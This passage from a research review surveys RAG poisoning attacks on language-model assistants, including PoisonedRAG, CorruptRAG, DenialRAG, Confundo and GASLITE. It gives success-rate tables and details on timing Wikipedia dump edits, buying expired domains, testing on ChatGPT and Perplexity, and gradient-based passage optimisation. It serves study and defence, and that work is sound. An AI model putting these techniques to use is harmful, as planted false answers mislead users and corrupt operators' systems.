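Zou and colleagues found that their attack sometimes failed even when all the retrieved passages were poisoned. In one example, the correct name for the CH3COO⁻ ion was "acetate" and the target answer was "sulfate ion". The false text first said that the ion is typically known as acetate and then renamed it, and GPT-3.5 answered "acetate". Zou and colleagues suggested that future attacks leave the correct answer out of the poisoned text.

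CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, instead uses one document per question, which mentions the correct answer in order to dismiss it. The basic version contains the target question, a claim that many outdated sources give the correct answer, and a claim that the latest data support the false one. This exploits language models' tendency to prefer information that appears recent. In a second version, a language model rewrites these claims as a continuous statement so that the document can also affect related questions. For example, a document planted for "What century do we live in?" might also change the answer to "Are we living in the 19th century?"

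Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 100 closed questions from each collection, with Contriever as the retriever and five retrieved passages. Across the four GPT models, the attacks succeeded on 85% to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 84% to 98% from HotpotQA and 85% to 96% from MS MARCO. One such document did nearly as well as five PoisonedRAG documents had done on older models. The attacker must know the correct answer to write the document, but answers about public facts are easy to find.

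The attacks in *ToxicRAG* and *One Shot Dominance* (2025) also do not rely on outnumbering genuine documents. *ToxicRAG*'s threat model allows one document per question. AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, supports the false answer with invented experts and institutions.

DenialRAG, an attack by Zhurekbay and colleagues, goes further in dismissing the correct answer. Its poisoned passage, of up to 100 words, states the false answer, names the correct one and explains why earlier sources were supposedly wrong. For example, the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, but the poisoned passage says it has 24 and claims that older summaries counted a two-part finale as one episode. This specific reason for rejecting the correct answer is the main novelty, although Zhurekbay and colleagues present the explicit denial itself as a departure from earlier single-document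 attacks. CorruptRAG's basic version already names the correct answer and calls it outdated.

To find out which parts of the passage mattered, they removed or altered one at a time and tested the results on four models. On Natural Questions, the full passage succeeded 79.0% of the time on average:

- Cutting the explanation down to a single sentence that denies the correct answer lowered the rate only slightly, to 75.8%.
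- Correcting a supposed mistake without naming the correct answer lowered it to 70.8%.
- Moving the denial to the end lowered it to 65.0%.
- Removing the denial altogether lowered it to 58.5%.

The denial accounts for much of the attack's advantage, and it works better when it names the answer the generator might otherwise give. This may explain the apparent conflict with the acetate case, where the false text mentioned the correct answer but gave no reason to think it was wrong.

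Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five single-document attacks on eight generators. These are the success rates on Natural Questions:

| Generator | Direct instruction | Plain false statement (PoisonedRAG) | "Outdated" claim, rewritten (CorruptRAG) | Invented authorities (AuthChain) | Explained denial (DenialRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 68% | 77% | 87% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 56% | 66% | 83% | 88% |
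| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 49% | 79% | 73% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84% | 50% | 83% | 65% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 33% | 44% | 51% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 55% | 82% | 60% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 46% | 76% | 38% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 34% | 49% | 60% | 48% | 60% |

Every generator, including the newest, had at least one attack that succeeded more than half the time, but no attack was best on all of them. DenialRAG was the most effective attack on the two small open models but lost nearly half its effect on GPT-5.5. CorruptRAG was the most effective on GPT-5.5, where its success rate reached 91% with HotpotQA. An attacker would have to guess which kind of document to use unless they could test several on the target's generator.

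Whether a direct instruction or a false statement is more dangerous depends heavily on the generator. In the table above, the success rate of direct instructions ranges from 34% on DeepSeek-V4-flash to 92% on GPT-5.2. In the PoisonedRAG paper, Zou and colleagues used five documents per question and found that instructions telling the generator what to answer succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 97% for their false statements. But when Zhang and colleagues allowed only one document per question, the instruction beat PoisonedRAG's plain false statement on all four of their models, for example by 85% to 69% on GPT-4o-mini.

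Absolute success rates also differ between studies. For the rewritten version of CorruptRAG on GPT-4o and Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues report 85% and Zhurekbay and colleagues report 44%, although both used Contriever as the retriever and five retrieved passages. The choice of questions is a likely cause. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, while Zhang and colleagues chose theirs at random, which can include questions the system already got wrong. Planting an answer is presumably easier when the system had no good one. The stricter selection gives a better estimate of how often an attack turns a correct answer into a false one.

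### Several attackers and one question

All these experiments have one attacker per question. Chen and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for the questions most worth attacking, such as which product to buy or what a candidate has said, because rival groups would want different answers. Their examples include fake reviews on Amazon and fake locksmith listings on Google Maps. These examples show that rivals manipulate the same sources, but they are not recorded attacks on RAG systems.

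Chen and colleagues simulated this competition with seven attack methods. In each round, they gave a randomly chosen question to between two and seven attackers, each with a different method and target answer. Every attacker added five documents, but the generator still received only five passages in total. The success rate of the black-box version of PoisonedRAG fell from 74% alone to 8% in competition. Some of this decline follows from the design of the test, since usually only one attacker can win, but most of it occurred because fewer of PoisonedRAG's documents were retrieved. They made up 97% of the retrieved passages when it was the only attacker and about 10% when there were others.

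GASLITE, which uses the retriever's weights to optimise its documents, was affected far less. It still took more than 99% of the places, although its success rate fell from 87% to 58%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the part of a document that gets it retrieved matters most when resources are limited.

Their head-to-head results don't entirely support this. CorpusPoison was designed only for retrieval, so Chen and colleagues had to add a false answer to its documents for it to compete. Against the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, it took 73% of the places to PoisonedRAG's 27%. But with Llama 3 8B as the generator, PoisonedRAG got its target answer 47% of the time and CorpusPoison only 25%. PoisonedRAG's few documents were more persuasive, so the generation condition can still decide the outcome once both attacks have a document in the top five.

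Competition between the attackers did not make the system much more likely to give the correct answer. Their success rates in that contest add up to 72%, close to what PoisonedRAG achieved alone with the same generator, so they mostly displaced each other's answers.

### What the attacker cannot remove

A poisoned document affects only the questions for which the retriever selects it. After adding their black-box documents for Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions they had not targeted. The retriever returned a poisoned document for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. One such document, about the number of Death Stars in *Star Wars*, came up for a question about how many seasons *The Clone Wars* has. This narrow reach limits the damage from each document, but an operator who monitors only overall accuracy would be unlikely to notice the attack because of it.

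The genuine passages also stay in the knowledge base, and any that reach the generator can make the attack fail. When Zou and colleagues tried to make a system name John Newton as the writer of the carol "What Child Is This?", the retriever also returned a genuine passage crediting William Chatterton Dix, and GPT-4 answered correctly.

Retrieving more passages should weaken an attacker who has a fixed number of documents. Zou and colleagues raised the number of passages from 5 to 50, so that only about a tenth of them were poisoned. The black-box attack still produced its target answer for 41% of HotpotQA questions, down from 99%. Longer inputs also take more computation to process.

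Retrieving more passages works less well against documents that explain the contradiction away. Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same as they increased the number of passages from 5 to 30. They then tested a stronger variant of this defence, called correct knowledge expansion, on Natural Questions. With one poisoned document per question, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, while basic CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. A plain false statement loses most of its effect once enough genuine passages contradict it, but CorruptRAG's document states in advance that such passages exist and are out of date.

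## How outsiders get text into Wikipedia and other sources

The success rates in these studies come mostly from experiments in which the researchers added the poisoned documents to the knowledge base themselves. Kim and colleagues' argument that a real attacker could do the same relies on open sources such as Wikipedia. But some sources that anyone can read, such as a government's published statistics, do not let outsiders add text. Wikipedia does, although other editors may remove a false statement before any RAG system copies it.

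### Live articles and periodic copies

A RAG assistant that searches the web can read a Wikipedia article soon after someone edits it. Many other RAG systems use a dump, which is a copy of the whole encyclopedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, publishes dumps on a regular schedule. Lewis and colleagues built their knowledge base from a dump, and so did Zou and colleagues in one of their experiments.

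A false edit on the live site affects an assistant only until an editor reverts it (restores the earlier text) and the assistant reads the article again. If Wikimedia copies the article before the reversion, the edit enters the dump and stays in the operator's knowledge base until the operator switches to a newer dump. An old dump can also protect an operator, since a system that still uses one from 2018 is unaffected by later edits.

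*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often a false edit would get into a Wikipedia dump. The paper is mainly about training data, since many language models learn from these dumps, but its results also apply to RAG systems that use the same files.

One study examined all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions from the comments editors left with their changes. Editors removed about half of the reverted edits within five minutes, but about 32% lasted more than an hour and about 10% lasted more than a day.

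Carlini and colleagues combined these times with an estimate of how accurately an outsider could predict when Wikimedia would copy each article. They concluded that an attacker who timed the edits well could get false text into the dump for 6.5% of English articles. The figure is much lower than 32% partly because they made the assumption least favorable to the attacker whenever the copying time was uncertain.

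They repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of these Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. Wikimedia can copy a small Wikipedia more quickly, so it is easier to predict when the copying will happen. They left out German, Chinese and Czech because they could not get the necessary dumps.

### How far to trust the 6.5% estimate

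Carlini and colleagues thought it would be unethical to test the attack on Wikipedia, so they made no edits and instead calculated the 6.5% figure from other people's past edits. The true figure could be higher or lower.

The estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia may be too high because it ignores the site's limits on how fast a user can edit, and the bans that editors would probably impose on someone who vandalised thousands of articles. It also assumes the best timing, chosen with hindsight. The paper acknowledges that an attacker would be unlikely to reach 6.5%.

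The estimate could be too low because it allows only one attempt per article, while a real attacker could try again. The method also assumes that each reversion undid the most recent edit, so it underestimated the duration of vandalism that predated that edit.

A more basic limitation is that the data on reversion times only cover edits that someone reverted. Much of what editors revert is presumably obvious vandalism. A plausible false date in a quiet article might go unnoticed for months and enter the next dump without any special timing. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could choose less active articles, or languages with fewer moderators. For an attacker who wants to change one fact rather than damage many articles, the chance of success could be well above 6.5%, or lower if many editors watch the article.

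The figure is also an average. If an attacker made one well-timed edit to every article, about 6.5% of the edits would reach the dump. This does not mean that 93.5% of articles are safe.

### What Wikimedia has changed

Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia about the problem before publishing, and the researchers acknowledged it. Carlini's team suggested that Wikimedia copy articles in random order, so that outsiders could not predict when it would reach a given article. They estimated that doing this over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles, provided that attackers did not use extra accounts to restore their edits. They also suggested holding each copy back for a day and applying corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Given how quickly editors revert malicious edits, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share they catch from about 50% to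 90%.

Wikimedia has since changed its dumps, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it stopped publishing a second dump each month and released files from a new export system alongside the old ones, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. The developers said the new files were more stable. An earlier entry, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, lists guaranteed service levels as an aim of the new system. By August 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page labelled the old XML dumps as deprecated and directed users to the new files. However, the developers had said in January that they had no plan to remove the old system's file of articles and related pages, which some users' software depends on.

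A monthly schedule gives attackers fewer opportunities, although Carlini and colleagues did not propose it as a remedy. Suppose an attacker tries to edit the same article before every dump and has an independent 6.5% chance of success each time. With 24 dumps a year, the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.935²⁴, or about 80%. With 12 dumps, it is about 55%. These numbers are only illustrative, because editors would probably block the attacker or protect the article long before the twelfth attempt. However, a false edit that gets in now stays in the newest dump for a month instead of one to three weeks.

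The new export system may also have made it easier or harder to predict when pages are copied. The 6.5% estimate describes the dumps as they worked in 2022 and would have to be measured again for the new files.

Some operators do not use these dumps. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, provides regularly updated copies of articles as readers see them and supplies single articles on request. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the public download site stopped carrying new copies of the Enterprise files in March 2025. Anyone can still get them with a free account. An operator who requests a single article receives whatever it contains at that moment, regardless of the dump schedule.

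### Using the estimate for attacks on RAG

Zou and colleagues cite the 6.5% figure to support their assumption that an attacker can add documents. Their attack needs only a few short texts, so they reason that editing a few Wikipedia articles would be enough. The figure is evidence that outsiders can sometimes get false text into a dump, but it is less useful for estimating how often a complete attack would succeed.

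The 6.5% figure comes from research on training data, where an attacker needs to control a certain share of the data. Carlini and colleagues compare it with earlier attacks that needed to poison only about 0.01% of a training set, so 6.5% is far more than those attacks required. An attacker on a RAG system instead needs particular passages, written for a particular question, to survive in Wikipedia, however small a share of it they make up.

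The main PoisonedRAG attack uses five poisoned documents per question. Suppose the attacker puts them in five different articles, and each edit has an independent 6.5% chance of reaching the dump. Then

P(at least one survives) = 1 − (1 − 0.065)⁵ ≈ 0.29

P(all five survive) = 0.065⁵ ≈ 0.000001

The attacker would usually have no poisoned documents in the dump, and would almost never have all five. A single poisoned document among five passages was still enough about half the time in tests by Zou and colleagues. The attacker could instead put all five texts in one edit, so that they would be kept or removed together. But five similar paragraphs that each begin with the same question would look strange in an encyclopedia, and editors might remove them faster than usual. The 6.5% figure applies much better to attacks that need only one document, such as CorruptRAG.

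Zou and colleagues also ran their attack on a full copy of English Wikipedia. They split the text of each article in the 20 December 2018 dump into 100-word passages, 21,015,324 in total, and added five poisoned documents for each target question. Without access to the retriever, they got the target answer for 95% of the questions from Natural Questions, 100% from HotpotQA and 94% from MS MARCO.

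This result is good evidence that Wikipedia's size offers little protection. It does not show whether an attacker can get text into Wikipedia, because the researchers added the texts to the finished database. No editor could revert them, and no software split them up along with the rest of an article. The 95% success rate therefore applies only if all five texts get in and stay intact. If one edit contained all five and had a 6.5% chance of surviving, the success rate for a single attempt would be about 0.065 × 0.95, or 6%.

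### Sources other than Wikipedia

Each kind of source has its own obstacles:

| Source | Who can add text | What can keep the text out of a RAG system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | Anyone who runs a website | The system's crawler may never visit the site, or the search engine may rank it too low |
| Forums and social networks | Anyone with an account | Moderators may remove the post |
| Pages on a fixed list of web addresses | The owner of each site, including anyone who buys an expired address | The operator may check whether the content has changed |
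| Company documents | Staff, and outsiders if the company indexes their messages | Access controls and review |
| Files on a user's own computer | The user, and anyone whose files the user saves | The user may not save the file |

Wikipedia is unusual in having both a large readership and many volunteers who check changes. An attacker's own website has no other editors, and a false page there can stay online for years. It is harder to get a search engine to rank a new, unknown page above established ones, though this is easier for obscure subjects, which may have few other pages.

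Even when operators use only a fixed list of trusted web addresses, an attacker can supply content by buying a listed domain that has expired. Carlini and colleagues studied ten image collections that researchers distribute as lists of web addresses, leaving each user to download the images. Some of the domains had expired and were for sale. For no more than $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control at least 0.01% of the images in any one collection. On the day the COYO-700M collection came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000. Its creators had spent nearly a year gathering the addresses, and some domains had expired in the meantime.

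The team bought some of the expired addresses to see whether anyone still requested the images. They recorded more than 800 downloads of the collections and could have poisoned each download. They also checked two of the collections for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

Training sets downloaded from a fixed list of web addresses can be poisoned when an address expires and an attacker buys it. A RAG operator who repeatedly downloads pages from such a list could have the same problem. The buyer can do more than an attacker who can only add documents, because the new page replaces the old one.

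Kim and colleagues' argument about open sources does not apply to a company's internal documents. Zou and colleagues suggest that an insider could add false text to a private knowledge base. An outsider might do the same if the company indexes emails or support requests from customers. In either case, the risk depends on whom the company allows to write to its documents and whether it tracks where each one came from. The Phantom attack targets an assistant that searches the files on a user's own computer, so the attacker first has to get a document onto that computer.

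### Citations as a guide for attackers

An attacker also has to know which sources a system uses. *The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity reveal this when they cite their sources to earn users' trust. An attacker can ask the target question, see which sites the assistant cites, and choose one that accepts contributions from strangers, such as Wikipedia, Reddit or LinkedIn. The attacker can also read the cited documents and imitate their wording, which may make a false document easier to retrieve.

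Unlike PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker, this one can query the deployed system and see which documents it retrieved.

Choi and colleagues tested how much imitating the wording helps the attack. A language model examined which parts of the question appeared in the retrieved documents, then used this analysis to write false ones. On Natural Questions, with the Contriever retriever and a small Llama 3.1 generator, an average of 3.66 of the top five passages were poisoned with the analysis and 3.43 without it. The system answered 6.1% of questions correctly with the analysis and 7.3% without it.

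The benefit was larger with BM25, a retriever that matches keywords instead of comparing vectors, where the average number of poisoned passages rose from 3.19 to 3.86. Even so, the attack was nearly as damaging without the information from the cited documents. Much of its strength probably comes from the false documents dismissing the correct answer as outdated, as CorruptRAG's do.

In a test with GPT-4o on medical exam questions, the persuasiveness of the poisoned documents mattered much more than how many were retrieved. PoisonedRAG's documents took all five places in the retrieval results, but accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 82.9% with Contriever as the retriever. Those from Choi and colleagues took fewer places and lowered accuracy to 42.5%. The knowledge base was a set of medical textbooks, which outsiders cannot edit, so the test shows how a generator handles false text but not how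 an attacker would deliver it.

How much attackers gain from knowing where to publish is harder to measure. They could guess that a general-purpose assistant uses Wikipedia, but citations would reveal more about a specialised assistant with unusual sources. Removing the citations would also prevent users from checking the answers, as Choi and colleagues recognise. For example, a user who sees that a claim about tax comes from an anonymous blog has a reason to doubt it.

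### From a published page to a stored passage

After an attacker publishes a page, the operator's crawler must visit and download it. Other software removes menus, advertisements and formatting, and may discard duplicates. A splitter then cuts the remaining text into passages, which the system embeds and ranks as usual. Some systems also use a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages.

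False text can get lost or damaged at any of these steps. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that many earlier experiments overestimated the danger because they skipped most of these steps. The test collections in those experiments often consist of short texts that need no splitting, and the experimenters added their poisoned documents as complete passages. A normal system might split a document halfway through the false text.

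A simple calculation shows how often this could happen. Suppose a system cuts text into passages of C tokens (words or parts of words) with no overlap, and a false text of L tokens starts at a random point in a longer document. If L is no greater than C, the chance that a cut falls inside the false text is

(L − 1) / C

If documents are split into passages of 128 tokens, a 40-token false text at a random position has a 39/128, or about 30%, chance of being cut. A text of more than 128 tokens is always cut. Operators overlap neighbouring passages to keep sentences and arguments together. If the overlap is at least as long as the false text, one passage always contains all of it.

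An attack can still work after a false text is cut into pieces, since one piece may still resemble the question and state the false answer. Hu and colleagues designed their attack, Confundo, to survive such cuts. They trained a small language model to write false texts and rewarded it for texts that a retriever would find, that led a generator to the target answer, and that read fluently. During training, they also cut the texts at random points and reworded the questions, so that the model learned to write texts that still worked after these changes.

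In the main tests, the attacker could not query the system and did not know its retriever, its generator, the length of its passages or how many it retrieved. For each question, Hu and colleagues placed one false text of at most 40 tokens in a longer document. The system used passages of 128 tokens and gave the top three to the generator. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 8B as the generator, Confundo produced the target answer 88% of the time. AuthChain, which cites invented experts and institutions, came second with 54%.

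Part of this gap may be due to length. AuthChain's texts averaged 115 words and Confundo's averaged 31. At the ratio of words to tokens that Hu and colleagues give, 115 words is more than 140 tokens, so a typical AuthChain text could not fit in one passage. Length is not the whole explanation, though, because Confundo's success rate fell from 88% to 59% when Hu and colleagues removed the part of the training that prepares for document processing. The retriever still found the text 91% of the time, down from 100%, which suggests that the pieces often resembled the question closely enough for the retriever to select them but no longer had the intended effect on the generator's answer.

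In the same experiment, removing the reward for producing the target answer reduced the retrieval rate to 5%, while removing the reward for retrieval reduced it only to 66%. This is hard to explain, because one would expect removing the retrieval reward to have the larger effect. The parts of the training seem to depend on each other, so these comparisons cannot precisely measure each part's contribution.

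Changing the system's settings made less difference to Confundo than to the earlier attacks:

- Confundo's success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across several generators, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- The retrieval rate was close to 100% even with retrievers that the team had not used in training, including one based on keywords.
- Adding a reranker lowered the success rate to 78%. AuthChain was again second, with 55%.
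- Rewording the questions lowered Confundo's success rate by 7%, while the other attacks lost 40% to 50%.

Longer passages helped some of the earlier attacks because the splitter cut the attackers' texts less often. They slightly weakened Confundo because its short text then made up a smaller part of the passage. An operator therefore cannot choose a passage length that works against every attack.

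Document processing is an obstacle for an attacker who writes a text for one particular set-up, but much less of one for an attacker who prepares for the processing. These experiments leave out the earliest obstacles, because Hu and colleagues assumed that the system would collect the attacker's documents. They did not test whether a moderator would delete the documents or a crawler would miss them.

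Hu and colleagues looked at cleaning in a separate demonstration, using a web page about an invented academic. At first, a RAG system that used the page correctly answered 40 questions about the academic. After they added false text that human visitors could not see, it correctly answered only 2. They present this as a way for website owners to stop others from using their content without permission. The demonstration also shows that if the operator's software keeps hidden text, a system can store false text that a moderator who checks only the visible page would miss.

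### Planted text in deployed assistants

Choi and colleagues tested the whole process on ChatGPT and Perplexity, so their false text had to get past real websites, crawlers and ranking systems. They first invented a person called Vyrelin Drosamir and published a profile on LinkedIn and Wikipedia. Both assistants then used the profile in their answers, but it did not have to compete with any genuine information.

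The larger test used questions on four kinds of subject: invented people, rare species, everyday matters and consumer products. For the invented people, the researchers first published "genuine" profiles. They kept only the questions that both assistants answered correctly from retrieved documents, then published false documents and asked again. The table shows how often an assistant cited a false document and how many answers were still correct.

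| Subject | ChatGPT: cited a false document | ChatGPT: correct afterwards | Perplexity: cited a false document | Perplexity: correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 75% | 40% | 100% | 30% |
| Rare species | 25% | 75% | 100% | 30% |
| Everyday questions | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Consumer products | 10% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

Perplexity was much easier to mislead than ChatGPT. Choi and colleagues attribute this to Perplexity relying more on recent and retrieved text, and ChatGPT more on what it learned in training. The two assistants also differed in how often they cited the false documents. For everyday questions and products, the share of answers that became wrong equaled the share that cited a false document. The main obstacle for those subjects seems to have been getting a false document retrieved, since the assistant's answer usually became wrong once that happened.

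One of the product questions was whether Americans can pay for an Oura Ring, a health tracker, from tax-free medical accounts. Perplexity first answered that they might be able to. The planted document claimed that the US tax authority had changed its rules in 2024, and Perplexity then said the ring was no longer eligible. This is a stronger example than the invented people, because real information about the product was available and a user could have lost money by believing the answer.

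However, the test had only ten everyday questions and ten product questions, so ChatGPT's 10% in each category represents a single question. The answer key also has at least one contradiction. It gives a scientific name for a snake called the ringed tree boa, but marks as false a statement that the snake is a recognised species with an official scientific name. Many of the everyday questions were obscure, such as whether Korean supermarkets on one Manhattan street give loyalty points for card payments. Few pages are likely to cover such a question, so a false page has few accurate ones to compete with. The results show that the attack is possible on deployed assistants, but they are a poor guide to how often it would work on popular subjects.

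A live assistant's answer to the same question can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a model update, and comparing answers before and after the attack cannot rule this out. But such reasons are unlikely to explain most of the changes, because the citations show that the assistant had retrieved the planted text.

Researchers planted all of these documents for a test. In *Exposing Pravda*, Châtelet (2025) investigates what he describes as a Russian effort to spread influence through Wikipedia and AI chatbots. The subtitle refers to pro-Kremlin forces "poisoning AI models and rewriting Wikipedia", but that isn't enough to establish RAG poisoning, because propaganda on public websites could affect a chatbot through training as well as retrieval. A citation to a planted page would show that the chatbot had retrieved it. Showing that the page changed the answer would also require a record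 of what the chatbot said without it. Choi and colleagues had such a record because they asked their questions before publishing anything, but people who investigate someone else's campaign usually start after the text is online.

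## What the attacker gains from publicly available models

Kim and colleagues also defend their choice of attacker by arguing that many RAG systems run models published by third parties. Outsiders can therefore run the same retriever and generator as the operator. How much this helps an attacker is less clear, because one who writes a false statement about the right subject may not need a copy of either model.

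### Why operators reuse published models

A retriever learns from examples, often questions paired with passages that answer them. MS MARCO's training set has more than half a million such pairs, and few operators could collect anything similar for their own documents. They also have little reason to try, because the published models are good. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025) note in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that seven of the ten best-performing retrievers at the time were open source. An operator can run such a model on its own computers, so confidential documents never leave the company.

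Operators also tend to choose the same few models. MiniLM, a small embedding model, had more than 300 million downloads from Hugging Face by February 2025. Operators who switch models must recompute the vector of every stored passage, because vectors from different models are not comparable. An attacker who prepares a text for MiniLM can therefore expect it to work on many systems, and to keep working for some time.

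Zou and colleagues study an attacker who has the retriever's weights because real systems such as Nvidia's ChatRTX use public retrievers by default. They also cite Kerckhoffs' principle that security should not depend on secrecy.

The ChatRTX example is evidence about deployments, but only about one product's default setting. Kerckhoffs' principle cannot show that attackers have the weights, because it is advice on how to test a system and would apply even if every operator used a secret retriever. The principle also works differently in cryptography, because a standard RAG system has no equivalent of the secret key, which protects messages even when the algorithm is public and can be replaced if it leaks.

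### Choosing words with the retriever's gradients

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, studied the most ambitious use of a retriever's weights. They looked for a single text that the retriever would return for as many different questions as possible. In the notation used earlier, with f_Q as the encoder for questions and f_T as the encoder for passages, they wanted the text a that maximises

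(1/n) Σ f_Q(qᵢ) · f_T(a)

The expression is the text's average similarity to n sample questions. It equals the dot product of f_T(a) with the average of the question vectors, so the attacker is looking for a text that scores highly against that average.

Finding such a text is difficult because words are discrete. An attacker can only replace a word with another one, not make it slightly more similar to a question. Trying every possible replacement would take far too long, since a retriever's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens.

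HotFlip, a method that other researchers developed in 2018 to fool text classifiers, uses gradients to narrow the search. Inside the retriever, each token has its own vector. The gradient g shows how the similarity score would respond if the vector at one position in the text moved slightly. If e is the vector of the current token and e′ is the vector of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the score is

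(e′ − e) · g

As an invented two-dimensional example, suppose g is (0.4, −0.1) and the current token's vector is (0.2, 0.5). Replacing it with a token at (1.0, 0.2) should raise the score by 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35, while a token at (0.1, 0.9) should lower it by 0.08. One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The program then computes the exact score for the most promising candidates, keeps the best one if it improves the text, and moves on to another position.

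Zhong and colleagues started from ordinary passages and repeated this step 5,000 times for each 50-token text. The results look like random lists of words, which makes them easier for a filter to catch. To make several texts, they first grouped questions with similar vectors, then wrote one text for each group.

### One text for thousands of questions

On Contriever, one such text reached the top 20 passages for 84.2% of the test questions from Natural Questions, none of which the attack had used to construct the text. With ten texts, the figure rose to 98.1%. The texts also worked on other collections. When Zhong and colleagues added 50 texts optimised on Natural Questions to a finance collection, at least one reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the finance questions.

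Other retrievers were far more resistant. On a version of DPR trained on Natural Questions, a single text reached the top 20 for 0.0% of the questions, and 50 texts reached it for 18.8%. With 500 texts, every retriever that Zhong and colleagues tested on Natural Questions returned at least one of them for at least half of the questions. Those 500 texts make up less than 0.02% of the collection, but they are many more than most RAG poisoning studies allow for one target question.

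These figures measure only retrieval, and a text made of unrelated words contains no false answer for the generator to repeat. Zhong and colleagues tested whether such a text could carry a message by fixing a conspiracy slogan at the start and optimising only the rest. With the slogan, the share of questions for which Contriever retrieved an inserted text fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one text in the corpus, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten.

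*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) reran the original code. The table shows the share of Natural Questions queries for which at least one added text reached the top 20.

| Retriever | One text, original | One text, rerun | 50 texts, original | 50 texts, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
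| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| DPR, trained on several collections | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

The results mostly agree, except for the one for Contriever-ms with a single text. Li and colleagues suspect a misprint in the original and asked about it, but had received no reply. Contriever-ms is Contriever with extra training on MS MARCO. The original figure suggests that this training almost removed the weakness, while the rerun suggests that it removed less than half.

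Li and colleagues also cut the time per text from about four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware by averaging the question vectors before the search instead of computing a gradient for each question separately. The results were about as good, so an attacker who has the weights needs little computing power.

### Why Contriever is unusually easy to attack

Contriever ranks passages by the dot product, which depends on the length of a passage's vector as well as its direction. In one experiment, Li and colleagues measured an average vector length of 1.69 for ordinary passages and 8.51 for optimised texts. Suppose the question's vector has length 1. An ordinary passage of average vector length that points almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, scores 0.9 × 1.69 = 1.52. An optimised text of average vector length with a cosine similarity of only 0.3 scores 0.3 × 8.51 = 2.55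 and ranks above it.

Dragon+, a newer retriever in the same experiment, also uses the dot product but was much more resistant. Its embeddings of the optimised texts were only about 8% longer than those of ordinary texts. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that retrievers using the dot product are generally more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so length cannot explain why some models that use it are easier to attack than others. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that these differences depend on how widely a model spreads its vectors. In the embedding model E5, even unrelated texts have fairly similar vectors, so one text can be close to many questions at once. MiniLM spreads its vectors more evenly and was harder to attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif present the explanations based on length and spread as correlations and leave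 causation to later research.

Contriever is also one of the most common retrievers in poisoning research. Zou and colleagues used it for their main experiment, and CorruptRAG and several others also used it in their tests. Ben-Tov and Sharif warn that it does not represent retrievers in general, so results on it may overstate what an attacker could achieve against a system with a different retriever.

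### GASLITE and newer retrievers

HotFlip is a fairly weak method, so a retriever that resists it may not resist a better one. Ben-Tov and Sharif developed a stronger attack, GASLITE, which replaces several tokens in each round and averages the gradient over many variants of the text. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, Zhong and colleagues assumed in their earlier experiments that the attacker controls the tokens themselves. This is unrealistic because an attacker publishes text, which the operator's software may split into different tokens from those the attacker optimised. GASLITE avoids this problem by discarding any replacement that would change when converted to text and back.

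"GASLITEing the Retrieval" tested nine retrievers on 50 questions from MS MARCO, adding one text for each question. Every text began with a toxic statement unrelated to the question, followed by up to 100 tokens meant to get the text retrieved. The table shows how often the text reached the top ten results when those tokens repeated the question, when HotFlip chose them, and when GASLITE chose them.

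| Retriever | Question repeated | HotFlip | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 59% | 35% | 100% |
| MiniLM | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| GTR-T5 | 57% | 27% | 100% |
| MPNet, cosine version | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Arctic | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Contriever | 96% | 49% | 100% |
| Contriever-ms | 59% | 73% | 100% |
| ANCE | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| MPNet, dot-product version | 45% | 98% | 100% |

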